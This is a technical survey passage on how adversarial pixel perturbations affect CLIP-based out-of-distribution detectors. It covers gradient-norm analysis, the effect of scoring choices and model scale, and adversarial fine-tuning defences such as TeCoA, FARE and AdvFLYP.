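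If all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the ratio is √n, which is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image and about 55 for a 32 × 32 one. Real gradients are less even, so their ratios are lower. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the ratios are about 310 and 44. If only 1% of the values in the larger image matter, all equally, its ratio is 39.

An encoder can seem insensitive to noise and still be easy to attack. The truck in the three-breed example has a cosine of 0.22 with "beagle" and needs 0.08 more to match the beagle photograph. For a perturbation of at most 1/255 per pixel value to add that much, the L1 norm of the cosine's gradient has to be about 20.4. Spread over 150,528 values, this is an average of 0.00014 per value, so changing one typical pixel value from its minimum to its maximum would move the cosine by only about 0.00014. If the gradient entries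 are Gaussian, random sign noise at 1/255 would typically move the cosine by 0.00026, and noise with a standard deviation of 20/255 would move it by about 0.005, compared with 0.08 for the chosen perturbation at 1/255.

More trials with random noise would not uncover the weakness, because the attack lies 310 standard deviations from the average of the noise. In the control by Inkawhich and colleagues, uniform noise at 16/255 barely affected detection, as this calculation predicts. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports a similar pattern for classification on CIFAR-10, where random noise lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean images from 85.1% to 81.2%, while an attack lowered it to 0.9%. Adding the noise to the attacked images raised accuracy only to 2.1%.

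The L1 norm also links an attack's strength to the size of the image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures, the L1 norm of the gradient before training grows as the square root of the input dimension, as it would if the L2 norm stayed constant while the gradient spread over more pixels. The paper also finds empirically that average gradient norms are closely related to vulnerability. However, the theorem covers networks with random initial weights, and CLIP's training could have changed the pattern.

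### Where the linear calculation stops

Under the linear approximation, noise should raise scores as often as it lowers them. This does not match the ImageNet-C results, where noise made the ID images harder to tell from OOD images.

Curvature can explain the difference. The next term in the expansion is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Under random sign noise, this term averages ½ε² times the sum of H's diagonal entries, which does not cancel because each δᵢ² equals ε² whatever the sign. The average grows with ε², so it can be negligible at ε = 1/255 and substantial at 20/255.

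Heavy random noise should cause more false rejections than false acceptances. *CLIPure* (2025) compared the embedding of a pure-noise image with those of a large set of words and found that most cosine similarities were near 0.15, with only a few much higher or lower. A photograph whose embedding drifts towards that of pure noise would lose its clear best match, so the detector would reject it. This is an inference, since *CLIPure* did not measure detection.

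Curvature also affects attacks, so ε‖g‖₁ can overestimate or underestimate what a full search with projected gradient descent achieves.

### Why a smaller image gives the attacker less

The same reasoning explains why Fort's Mahalanobis detector degraded far less when the attacker could change only the original 32 × 32 pixels instead of the enlarged 384 × 384 image.

Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel value as a weighted average of nearby old ones, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Because this operation is linear, enlarging a perturbed image is the same as enlarging the image and the perturbation separately and then adding them. If the original perturbation changes each pixel value by at most ε, so does the enlarged one, because averaging can't produce a larger change. Every low-resolution attack is therefore also available at high resolution, so the best high-resolution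 attack is at least as strong as the best low-resolution one.

A low-resolution attacker cannot reproduce every high-resolution perturbation, because it has to change whole patches together and cannot raise one pixel value while lowering its neighbour. Enlarging an image from 32 to 384 pixels turns each original pixel into roughly a 12 × 12 patch. This restriction does not weaken the attack if the gradient has the same sign across each patch. If the 144 signs in a patch are random, their effects mostly cancel and the attack becomes about 12 times weaker. Bilinear resizing blends neighbouring patches, which adds to the cancellation.

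Fort's AUROC figures correspond to a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations at low resolution and 3.2 at high resolution. The ratio of these shifts, four, lies between the two cases, which suggests that neighbouring gradient entries partly agree. This inference is loose because Fort's attack took many steps and the low-resolution test used only 32 images.

The subset argument can fail with other resizing methods. Bicubic resizing, which CLIP's standard preprocessing uses, has some negative weights, so a change of at most ε to the small image can exceed ε in places after the image is enlarged.

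### How far MCM can move

The calculation so far treats the score as one function of the pixels. Splitting it at the image embedding shows which part of the system the attacker has to control. Let z be the image embedding and tₖ the text embedding of class k, all scaled to length 1, and let pₖ be the softmax value for class k. Differentiating pₖ with respect to z gives

∇pₖ = [pₖ(1 − pₖ)/τ] · (tₖ − mₖ)

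where mₖ is the average of the other text embeddings, weighted by their softmax values. The product pₖ(1 − pₖ) is at most ¼. Neither tₖ nor mₖ is longer than 1, so their difference has a length of at most 2. The slope of pₖ is therefore at most 1/(2τ). Since this holds for every class, it also holds for the largest softmax value, and

|MCM(x′) − MCM(x)| ≤ ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ / (2τ)

Rotating the truck's embedding five degrees towards "beagle" moves it by about 0.083. At temperature 1, the bound limits the resulting change in MCM to 0.041, and the actual change is 0.018, from 0.338 to 0.356. At temperature 0.01, the bound rises to 4.1, which is uninformative because the score cannot exceed 1.

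The bound alone does not show that a detector is safe. That would require a proof that no perturbation within the budget can move the embedding further than some limit.

### Why rescaling the score does not help

Raising the temperature τ from 0.01 to 1 makes the maximum slope in the bound 100 times smaller, so a given movement of the embedding can change the score much less. But it also brings the scores of ordinary ID and OOD images closer together. The gap between the beagle's and the truck's scores shrinks from 0.213 to 0.018.

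Dividing every score and the threshold by 100 makes all slopes 100 times smaller, but it shrinks the distance from the truck's score to the threshold by the same factor, so the same perturbation still gets the truck accepted. The perturbation also works after any other strictly increasing change of scale, provided that the threshold changes with it.

Changing the temperature can alter which of two images scores higher, but it can't prevent the attack in the three-breed example. Once the attacker has raised the truck's first cosine by 0.08, the truck's cosines are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, the same as the beagle photograph's. Any score computed only from these three numbers is therefore the same for both images at every temperature. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how far the embedding has to move to close the gap between ID and OOD images, compared with how far the attacker's changes to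 the pixels can move it.

On real images, that distance can be smaller than in the example. Ming and colleagues, testing with 100 ImageNet classes, put the threshold for the highest cosine at about 0.26 and the second-highest cosine of OOD images at about 0.23. An OOD image with that second-highest cosine can pass if its cosine with one class name rises by at most 0.03, which takes a rotation of its embedding of less than two degrees. Their MCM threshold is 0.011, just above 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 classes. That gap is small because of the number of classes and the temperature, so it can't be used by itself to judge robustness.

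A low temperature can make an attack look weaker than it is if the evaluation attacks only the softmax score. When the softmax value is very close to 1, its gradient is close to zero and may round to zero. The attacker can avoid this by following the gradient of the cosines instead, or of the highest cosine minus the others.

### Do negative labels or image regions change the argument?

NegLabel and GL-MCM use the same encoder as MCM, so neither gives the detector a second source of information about the image. This is an inference from their formulas, and there are no measurements of either score under attack to test it.

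For NegLabel, let a_in be the average of the inside text embeddings, weighted by their exponentials in the score, and a_out the same average for the negative labels. The gradient with respect to the image embedding is

∇S = [S(1 − S)/τ] · (a_in − a_out)

The gradient's length is at most 1/(2τ), the same limit as for MCM, whether the list has ten negative labels or 10,000. Averaging the score over groups of labels does not change this limit either.

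Negative labels can still increase the distance the attacker has to move the embedding. With "vehicle" as the outside word, the truck's best inside cosine minus its outside cosine is −0.06, and the beagle's is +0.15. To match the beagle, the attacker has to raise this difference by 0.21, instead of raising one cosine by 0.08. If the embeddings of "beagle" and "vehicle" have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, this takes a displacement of at least 0.21, about two and a half times as far as without the negative label. A smaller displacement is enough if the threshold lies below the beagle's score.

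With thousands of labels, "lorry" or "van" could become the truck's best outside match once its match with "vehicle" has weakened. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so moving the truck's embedding away from one probably moves it away from the others too. How much harder the full list makes the attack depends on the encoder and the image.

GL-MCM's regional term might make false acceptances easier to cause and false rejections harder. The term keeps the highest softmax value found in any region, so an attacker needs to raise the value in only one of 196 regions to get the truck accepted, but has to lower it in every region where a breed name matches well to get the beagle rejected. The attacker can change a region's value by altering pixels anywhere in the image, because the transformer's earlier layers mix information across all of it.

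### How embeddings move under attack

*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that attacks move CLIP's embeddings in a particular direction, while weak random noise barely moves them. The paper compared each image's embedding before and after a change to its pixels, using eight fine-grained datasets and attacks on CLIP's class predictions. In a two-dimensional projection of the movements, the attacked images form a separate cluster far from the origin, which means they moved a long way in similar directions. Clean images with weak random noise stay near the origin. The projection keeps only the main directions of movement, but the attacked embeddings are also the furthest from the clean ones when measured by cosine similarity and distance.

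The effect of a perturbation on the score depends on the direction in which it moves the image embedding, as well as the distance. If noise moved a 512-dimensional embedding in a random direction, only about 1/√512 of the movement, or 4%, would typically lie along the embedding of a given class name. Raising the cosine similarity with that name by 0.08 would take a displacement of about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2 between vectors of length 1. These figures are only illustrative, because CLIP's embeddings don't fill the space evenly, but they show how noise can move an embedding noticeably and leave the score almost unchanged.

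*CLIPure* ranked words by their cosine similarity to a CIFAR-10 image before and after an attack. The clean image's similarities were fairly stable across the ranks, while the attacked image had abnormally high similarities to words for the wrong category. This kind of shift in the embedding would cause a detector to accept a truck as a beagle, though the example concerns a single image and an attack on its label.

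In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, perturbations made to attack separate image classifiers also shifted CLIP's embeddings, even at small perturbation budgets. The distance between the average clean embedding and the average attacked embedding grew steadily with the budget. Unrelated shifts would largely cancel in such an average, so part of the shift must be common to many images. Some attack detectors use this common shift.

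The distances in these studies can't be used directly in the bound on MCM. Malik and colleagues measure drift before scaling the embeddings to length 1, so part of it may be a change in length, which doesn't affect cosine similarity. Their attacks also started from images of known classes and aimed at a wrong label. The bound requires a measurement of how far unit-length embeddings move when an attacker raises the detection score of an OOD image, which these studies don't provide.

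The linear account does not explain all of their results. Random noise at 4/255, the same size as the attack, restored almost none of the correct labels, as the calculation predicts. Noise at 48/255 restored many of them and moved the embeddings of attacked images back towards those of clean images with the same noise. In a linear model, noise would add its own random effect and leave the attack's effect unchanged. The attack must therefore depend on a precise pattern of pixel changes, which strong noise disrupts more than it disrupts the content of the photograph.

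## Do larger models and broader pretraining make the scores harder to attack?

The linear estimate of an attack's strength depends on the number of pixel values and the gradient of the score, and does not include the number of parameters or training images. Scale could still help by widening the gap between ID and OOD scores, so that an attacker must change the score more, or by flattening the gradient, so that each pixel change has less effect. There is some evidence that scale widens the gap on ordinary images. Larger encoders have failed under gradient attacks, as smaller ones have, but no experiment so far has isolated the effect of size.

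### What scale does on ordinary images

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 ImageNet models trained without text. The CLIP models varied in architecture and were trained on 80 million to two billion image–text pairs. The ID images came from ImageNet, and the OOD images came from the four usual collections and ImageNet-O, a set of natural photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to accept as ID. The zero-shot models used MCM as the detection score, and the others used the highest softmax probability.

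Tu and colleagues found that among CLIP models trained on the same source, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at detecting out-of-distribution images. The link was weaker for the ImageNet models and unclear for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet alone. Larger encoders are usually more accurate, so this suggests that size helps on ordinary images. The evidence is indirect because the study did not vary size while holding accuracy and data fixed.

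The source of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Models trained on OpenAI's data and models trained on LAION's followed separate trends, and at equal accuracy the OpenAI-trained models detected OOD images better on three of the five test sets. Fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet-12K, which has more classes, before the usual 1,000 classes also improved detection on all five test sets without improving accuracy.

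In Inkawhich and colleagues' tests on clean images, larger encoders did not always separate ID from OOD images better. With 100 ImageNet classes as the ID set, the average AUROC over the four usual OOD collections rose from 93.3% for LAION's ViT-B/32 to 95.3% for its ViT-L/14. Among OpenAI's encoders, it rose from 93.8% for ViT-B/32 to 94.7% for ViT-B/16, then fell to 93.6% for ViT-L/14. At the usual threshold, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 accepted 41% of the OOD images, compared with 30% for its ViT-B/16.

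Even the LAION improvement is small compared with the effect of an attack. Under the Gaussian model used earlier, it widens the gap between ID and OOD scores from 2.1 to 2.4 standard deviations. Fort's attack at 1/255 moved a CLIP detector's scores by at least 4.1 standard deviations. The tasks and scores differ, but a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation would offset only about 6% of such a shift.

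### White-box attacks on six CLIP encoders

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked three OpenAI encoders and three LAION encoders in the same way, although their study was not designed to test the effect of size. The attack had full access to the encoder and used a perturbation budget of 16/255 to push each ID image's features away from their starting point. The first four numeric columns show the percentage of attacked ID images that the detector rejected. Without an attack, it rejects 5% of ID images.

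| Encoder | Oxford-Pet | Food101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 | Accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 85.0% | 76.9% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 76.8% | 90.6% | 95.8% | 50.4% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 93.5% | 87.8% | 97.2% | 62.7% | 3.3% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 69.3% | 84.1% | 96.8% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 96.5% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 80.6% | 1.4% |
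| LAION ViT-H/14 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 85.3% | 1.3% |

Larger models did worse on this measure. Among the LAION encoders, the share of rejected images rose with model size on all four tasks. Among the OpenAI encoders, ViT-L/14 did worse than ViT-B/32 on all four, while ViT-B/16 was the most resistant on two tasks and the least resistant on one. The two B models have almost the same number of parameters but use different patch sizes (32 and 16 pixels), so model size does not explain the differences between them.

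On ImageNet-100, the training source mattered more than encoder size. LAION's ViT-B/32 rejected 23 percentage points more of the attacked images than OpenAI's, and for ViT-L/14 the difference was 18 points. Moving from the smallest to the largest encoder added about 12 points for OpenAI and 11 for LAION. But on Oxford-Pet, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 rejected more than LAION's.

Accuracy under attack shows no such pattern. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was more accurate than the two smaller OpenAI encoders on every task, but its accuracy never exceeded 8.2%. Among the LAION encoders, accuracy fell with size on Oxford-Pet, from 1.0% to 0.2%, but was higher for the two larger encoders on ImageNet-20. All these figures are so close to zero that they are weak evidence of which encoder is more robust.

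### Why the larger encoders may only look weaker

The table shows that size did not protect these encoders from attack. It is much weaker evidence that size makes encoders more vulnerable, because several other factors could produce the same pattern.

The spread of the clean scores affects how fragile a detector looks. The threshold accepts 95% of clean ID images, so it lies about 1.64 standard deviations below their average score. Suppose an attack lowers the average score by 0.03 in two detectors, whose clean scores have standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.01. The first detector's scores fall by one standard deviation, and it rejects 26% of the attacked images. The second's fall by three, and it rejects 91%. A larger encoder with more tightly clustered scores would therefore look more fragile even if the attack moved its scores no further. The extra false rejections would still affect anyone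 who sets the threshold this way, but they would not mean that the encoder's gradient is steeper.

A larger encoder may also start with a wider gap between ID and OOD scores, which the rejection rate does not measure. The Gaussian model shows roughly how much this matters on ImageNet-100. For LAION, going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 increases the fall in ID scores from 2.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, but the clean gap grows by more, from 2.1 to 2.4. If the OOD images stay unchanged, the estimated AUROC between attacked ID images and OOD images is 40% for the smaller encoder and 43% for the larger one. For OpenAI, the estimate falls from 56% to 48% with the same increase in size. The apparent disadvantage of size therefore disappears for LAION but remains for OpenAI, and the detector ends up close to chance in both families.

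Another problem is that Away From Start does not target the MCM score, so it may suit the geometry of some encoders better than others. In *Backbone is All You Need*, fake-image detectors built on CLIP, DINOv2 and another vision transformer resisted perturbations computed on the encoder's output features. They lost much of that resistance when the attacker optimised the perturbation on the output of a linear layer after the encoder. A ranking of encoders under a feature attack may therefore change when the attack targets the detection score.

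The budget of 16/255 is also large. Most of the rejection rates on the three easier tasks are above 80% at that budget, which leaves little room for differences. Inkawhich and colleagues tested smaller budgets only with white-box access to one encoder, ViT-H/14, so there is no comparison by size at 1/255 or 4/255. They also compared sizes only for false rejections, so there is no measurement of whether a larger encoder makes it harder to get a truck accepted as a pet.

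Transferred attacks cannot fill that gap, because their success depends on how well the source model matches the target. Perturbations of pet photographs computed on LAION's ViT-B/32 caused OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to reject 93.6% of the images and its ViT-L/14 to reject 83.1%. With LAION's ViT-H/14 as the source, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 rejected 79.4% and its ViT-L/14 rejected 96.0%. The order also reversed on Food101, so a test with only one source can't show which target is more robust.

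### Thirty-six models and changes that nobody optimised

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that scale improves robustness. They tested 36 vision models, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified ImageNet images that a model misclassified after the images were altered. This rate measures class predictions, and the study did not include a detection score.

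A tenfold increase in training data went with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower on average, and a tenfold increase in parameters with one 13.4 points lower. Larger models usually have more training data (the correlation in this sample was 0.59), so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

In this fit, ten times as much data lowers the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point. The separate effects of model size and data are uncertain because the fit uses only 36 models, which also differ in architecture and training objective. CLIP models followed the data trend poorly. Attacks succeeded least often against DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million curated images, with a success rate of 10.3% against its largest version.

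But none of the changes in the study came from a search against the model. There were six kinds:

- random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, drawn uniformly from a fixed range
- two families of preset geometric masks laid over the picture
- objects cut out and pasted onto a plain or noisy background
- the artificial damage of ImageNet-C
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the classes

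Zimmerli and colleagues accurately call the setting black-box, since the changes use no gradients. They suggest that future work use gradient-based attacks to test whether the trends hold.

Resistance to changes like these is weak evidence of resistance to a worst-case attack. A random brightness shift moves an image along a single direction. A model can learn to ignore that direction, along with those for contrast, hue and saturation, and still respond to any of the other 150,000 or so directions open to an attacker who chooses each pixel value. Such resistance can also be narrow. In the same study, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures with coloured masks, and the resulting models coped well with masks of other shapes but not with masks in colours they had not seen.

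An average over a fixed list of image changes can also hide the most damaging one. One CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on two billion filtered pairs had a lower average attack success rate than another trained on 400 million pairs, 24.0% against 27.1%. But under the heaviest circle mask, it failed on 87.7% of the pictures, against 83.0% for the other. An attacker could therefore reverse the ranking just by choosing from a couple of dozen preset changes.

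Detection scores show the same gap between random and adversarial changes. Mirzaei and Mathis tested CATEX, which uses a CLIP encoder, alongside three detectors built on ordinary convolutional networks. CATEX is trained on the task, so it is not zero-shot, and none of the four detectors has an adversarial defence. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, CATEX had the highest average AUROC under 15 kinds of random corruption, at 74.9%. Under PGD at 8/255 it had the lowest, at 0.8%, while the others scored between 1.8% and 4.2%. The differences between scores this low are not meaningful, but CATEX had lost the advantage it held under random corruption.

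### Gradient attacks across sizes

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on three sizes of DINOv2, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. The task was image retrieval, which ranks photographs by similarity to a query. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% when every relevant photograph ranks above all the others. The attack used 50 steps and a budget of 3/255 to lower the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and the attacked query, much as Away From Start does.

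| DINOv2 encoder | Clean | PGD | Transformation-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 84.5% | 0.46% | 0.63% |
| ViT-B | 88.2% | 0.46% | 0.87% |
| ViT-L | 88.9% | 0.46% | 1.56% |

The attack in the last column randomly transforms blocks of the image during the search so that the perturbation survives later processing. Belousov and colleagues conclude that capacity alone offers no protection. That is right at this budget, where fourteen times as many parameters made no practical difference. But three identical results of 0.46% suggest that the measure has reached its floor, so this test could not show whether the larger encoder is slightly more robust at a budget such as 0.5/255.

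Encoder size did matter when Belousov and colleagues put a defence in front of the encoder. They reduced each colour channel to three levels and spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Against the transformation-based attack, precision recovered to 72% with ViT-S and 89% with ViT-L. The attacker did not know about the defence, so the result shows that the larger encoder tolerates coarse images better, but not whether it resists an attacker who knows about the defence.

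Anomaly detection, where a system sees a few normal examples of an object and must flag defective ones, is closer to OOD detection. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a detector that uses the smallest DINOv2 encoder to compare patches of a test image with patches from four normal images. On the industrial dataset MVTec-AD, its AUROC fell from 97.5% to 25.8% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. This result measures detection under a gradient attack, but it covers only one encoder, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would be more robust.

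Other recent tests also cover only class predictions. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) applies PGD to CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 and compares the classification accuracy of several defences on each. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tests transformers with visible patches optimised on convolutional networks. Broader pretraining did not consistently help in that test. The patches fooled a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1k 66.4% of the time and one trained on the much broader ImageNet-21k 40.0% of the time, but they fooled DINOv3, which learned from far more images than either, 65.2% of the time. Since the attacker never used the transformers' gradients, the differences may again reflect how closely each model matches the networks used to make the patches.

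### Undefended detectors on different backbones

Papers that propose robust detectors usually test ordinary ones for comparison, so their tables include results for many kinds of undefended encoders. The most informative comparison is in *Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same detector on two versions of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. One version had ordinary ImageNet pretraining, and the other had adversarial pretraining, in which the network learns from images perturbed to mislead it. The detector scores an image by its distance to the nearest normal images in feature space. In each test, one CIFAR-10 class counted as normal and the other nine as outliers.

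In every row of the table, the attacker perturbed both normal images and outliers. The figures from Mirzaei and Mathis are averages over five OOD collections, with ImageNet as the ID data.

| Detector and encoder | Source | Budget | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, ResNet | Mirzaei and Mathis | 4/255 | 91.2% | 0.7% |
| CSI, ResNet | Mirzaei and Mathis | 4/255 | 82.2% | 0.9% |
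| DHM, WideResNet | Mirzaei and Mathis | 4/255 | 80.7% | 0.1% |
| CATEX, CLIP ViT | Mirzaei and Mathis | 4/255 | 93.5% | 0.5% |
| Patch distance, DINOv2 ViT-S | Khan and Krawczyk | 8/255 | 97.5% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-18, ordinary pretraining | Mirzaei and colleagues | 4/255 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-18, adversarial pretraining | Mirzaei and colleagues | 4/255 | 89.7% | 62.4% |

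CLIP's broad pretraining gave CATEX the best clean result among the four ImageNet detectors but no visible protection against attack. The DINOv2 detector's 25.8% is not evidence that DINOv2 is more robust than the others, because it was measured on a different dataset and with an indirect attack that may have missed part of the damage. The patch distance gives an unstable gradient, so Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to imitate it and used that network's gradient for the attack.

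The last two rows have the same architecture and scoring rule, so the 62-point difference must come from the pretrained weights. No comparison by size or amount of data shows a difference nearly as large. Adversarial pretraining lowered clean AUROC by about four points here, and its benefit varied. On MVTec-AD, the robust version reached only 30.1% under attack, even with perturbations limited to 2/255. With all of CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it fell from 76.6% to 40.2%, which is below chance.

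### Two readings of the evidence

A consistent trend across 36 models and many kinds of change supports the view that scale brings some robustness. Many real disturbances are of this sort. Bad light, compression and dirty lenses are not optimised against an encoder, and an unskilled attacker may have only crude tools. Scale also helps alongside other defences. The larger DINOv2 encoder recovered more with the dithering defence, and Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger adversarially trained networks did better against strong gradient attacks.

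The opposing view is that scale brings no useful robustness without adversarial training. Ordinary pretraining does not penalise large gradients with respect to the pixels, so there is no reason to expect more of it to shrink them. The measurements fit this view. Retrieval precision under PGD was the same for three sizes of DINOv2, the CLIP-based CATEX collapsed just as the ResNets did, and the largest CLIP encoders rejected attacked photographs most often.

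Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Almost all the evidence for the first view comes from input changes that were not optimized to fool the model, and almost all the evidence for the second comes from changes that were, so both views can be true. The second has better evidence about the worst case, but its claim of "no protection" goes further than the data support. Most of the gradient attacks used budgets at which every undefended model had already failed, so they cannot distinguish an encoder that breaks at 0.2/255 from one that breaks at 2/255. That difference is unimportant to someone who expects attacks at 8/255, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether still larger models might eventually become robust without added defenses.

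### An experiment that would separate size, data and objective

The cleanest design would train a set of encoders that differ in one respect at a time. The baseline could be a ViT-B trained with CLIP's contrastive method on 400 million pairs from one source. Three more runs would change only the number of parameters. Two would change only the number of distinct pairs, say to 80 million and two billion, while keeping the number of training steps the same. One would draw 400 million pairs from a different source. Two would change the objective, one to self-supervised training on the images alone and the other to an adversarial version of the contrastive method. Repeating the three other sizes with adversarial training would bring the total from nine runs to twelve and show whether size helps only when training is adversarial.

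All the encoders should use the same patch size and image resolution, because otherwise an effect of resolution could be mistaken for an effect of parameter count. Large models often take larger images, which give the attacker more values to change. Going from 224 × 224 to 384 × 384 pixels nearly triples the number of values. If the L2 norm of the gradient stayed the same and spread evenly over them, an attack with the same per-value budget would become 1.7 times as strong.

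The attack has to target the detection score and meet the other requirements for a fair test described earlier. MCM would work for the encoders trained with text. Image-only encoders have no text embeddings, so comparing all the encoders would also require a shared image-based score, such as the distance to the nearest ID images. Perturbation budgets should start well below 1/255, where detection has not yet collapsed.

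Two results would then answer the question for each encoder. The budget at which AUROC falls to 50% shows how much perturbation the detector tolerates. Comparing how far the scores move at a fixed budget with the score gap between clean ID and OOD images shows whether any improvement comes from a flatter gradient or only from a wider gap. If scale alone protects, the 50% budget should rise with model size while data and objective stay fixed. If only adversarial training protects, that budget should stay nearly flat across sizes and jump when the objective changes.

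A first version would need no pretraining, because the models that Tu and colleagues tested are public. They include CLIP encoders trained on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and two billion pairs. Attacking their MCM scores at small budgets would not control for everything, but it would produce the first curves of worst-case detection against model size and pretraining data. The size of any trend would matter as much as its direction. If scale doubled the 50% budget from 0.2/255 to 0.4/255, the effect would be real, but both encoders would still fail at 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

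## Can the image encoder be trained so that its detection scores hold?

Among the undefended detectors compared above, adversarial pretraining made the biggest difference, raising a small network's AUROC under attack from 0% to 62%. Researchers have also trained CLIP's image encoder on perturbed images, and these encoders classify attacked images far better than ordinary CLIP. Whether they also improve OOD detection is unknown. A literature search found no tests of OOD detection, on clean or attacked images, for TeCoA or FARE, the two methods on which later work builds. The papers on their successors focus on classification, retrieval and image description.

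### Two training objectives

TeCoA and FARE fine-tune only the image encoder of a pretrained CLIP model. At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation of a training image that raises the loss most within the budget. The optimiser then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image.

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023. For an image x of class y, the loss is

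L_TeCoA(x, y) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)]

where sₖ is the cosine between the perturbed image x + δ and the name of class k. The loss is low when a perturbed beagle stays closer to "beagle" than to the other names.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, dropped the labels and the text. Their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses

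L_FARE(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original, with both outputs taken before scaling to length 1. The loss keeps the embedding of every perturbed image close to the original model's embedding of the clean image. Since δ = 0 is within the budget, the loss also keeps clean embeddings close to their original values.

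Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE to fix a weakness of TeCoA, which trains against a fixed list of ImageNet class names. TeCoA's loss has no term that preserves an image's cosine similarities with words outside that list, and a zero-shot user may need any of them. Both methods take little computation; two passes through ImageNet with ten-step PGD took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

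### Accuracy gained and lost

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the ViT-L/14 encoder on 13 datasets that neither method had trained on. The table gives average classification accuracy.

| Encoder (training budget) | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
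| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE loses less accuracy on clean images at both training budgets. The robust encoders also resisted transferred attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images to ruin the captions of LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP as its image encoder, and then swapped in a robust encoder. The caption quality score was 3.1 with the original encoder and between 95.7 and 115.5 with the robust ones. An attacker who computes perturbations on ordinary CLIP would therefore probably fail, but the robust weights are also public, so the attacker could compute perturbations on those instead.

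Results on smaller encoders are much worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared defences for ViT-B/32 at 4/255 in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*. Over ten fine-grained datasets, TeCoA raised average accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 11.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 63.7% to 32.8%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 64.4% to 39.5%, whereas in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests it rose slightly, as expected of a method that trains on ImageNet labels. The gap is too large for the encoder alone to explain, so training settings probably matter a great deal, and TeCoA does not provide one fixed level of robustness.

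The ranking of the two methods isn't stable either. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained both on ViT-B/32 and measured their accuracy under three attacks at 1/255 on 14 datasets. TeCoA averaged 33.0% and FARE 22.1%, although FARE again did better on clean images.

### What came after TeCoA and FARE

Xing and colleagues argue that ImageNet labels are the wrong data to train on, because CLIP learned from varied captions. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses one million image–text pairs from the web and CLIP's own contrastive loss. The attack perturbs a batch of images jointly to break their matches with the texts, and the encoder learns to restore those matches. A fuller version adds penalties when a perturbed image's embedding moves away from the clean image's embedding, or from the embedding that the original encoder gives the same perturbed image. It applies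 similar penalties to the softmax values.

| ViT-B/32 encoder | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

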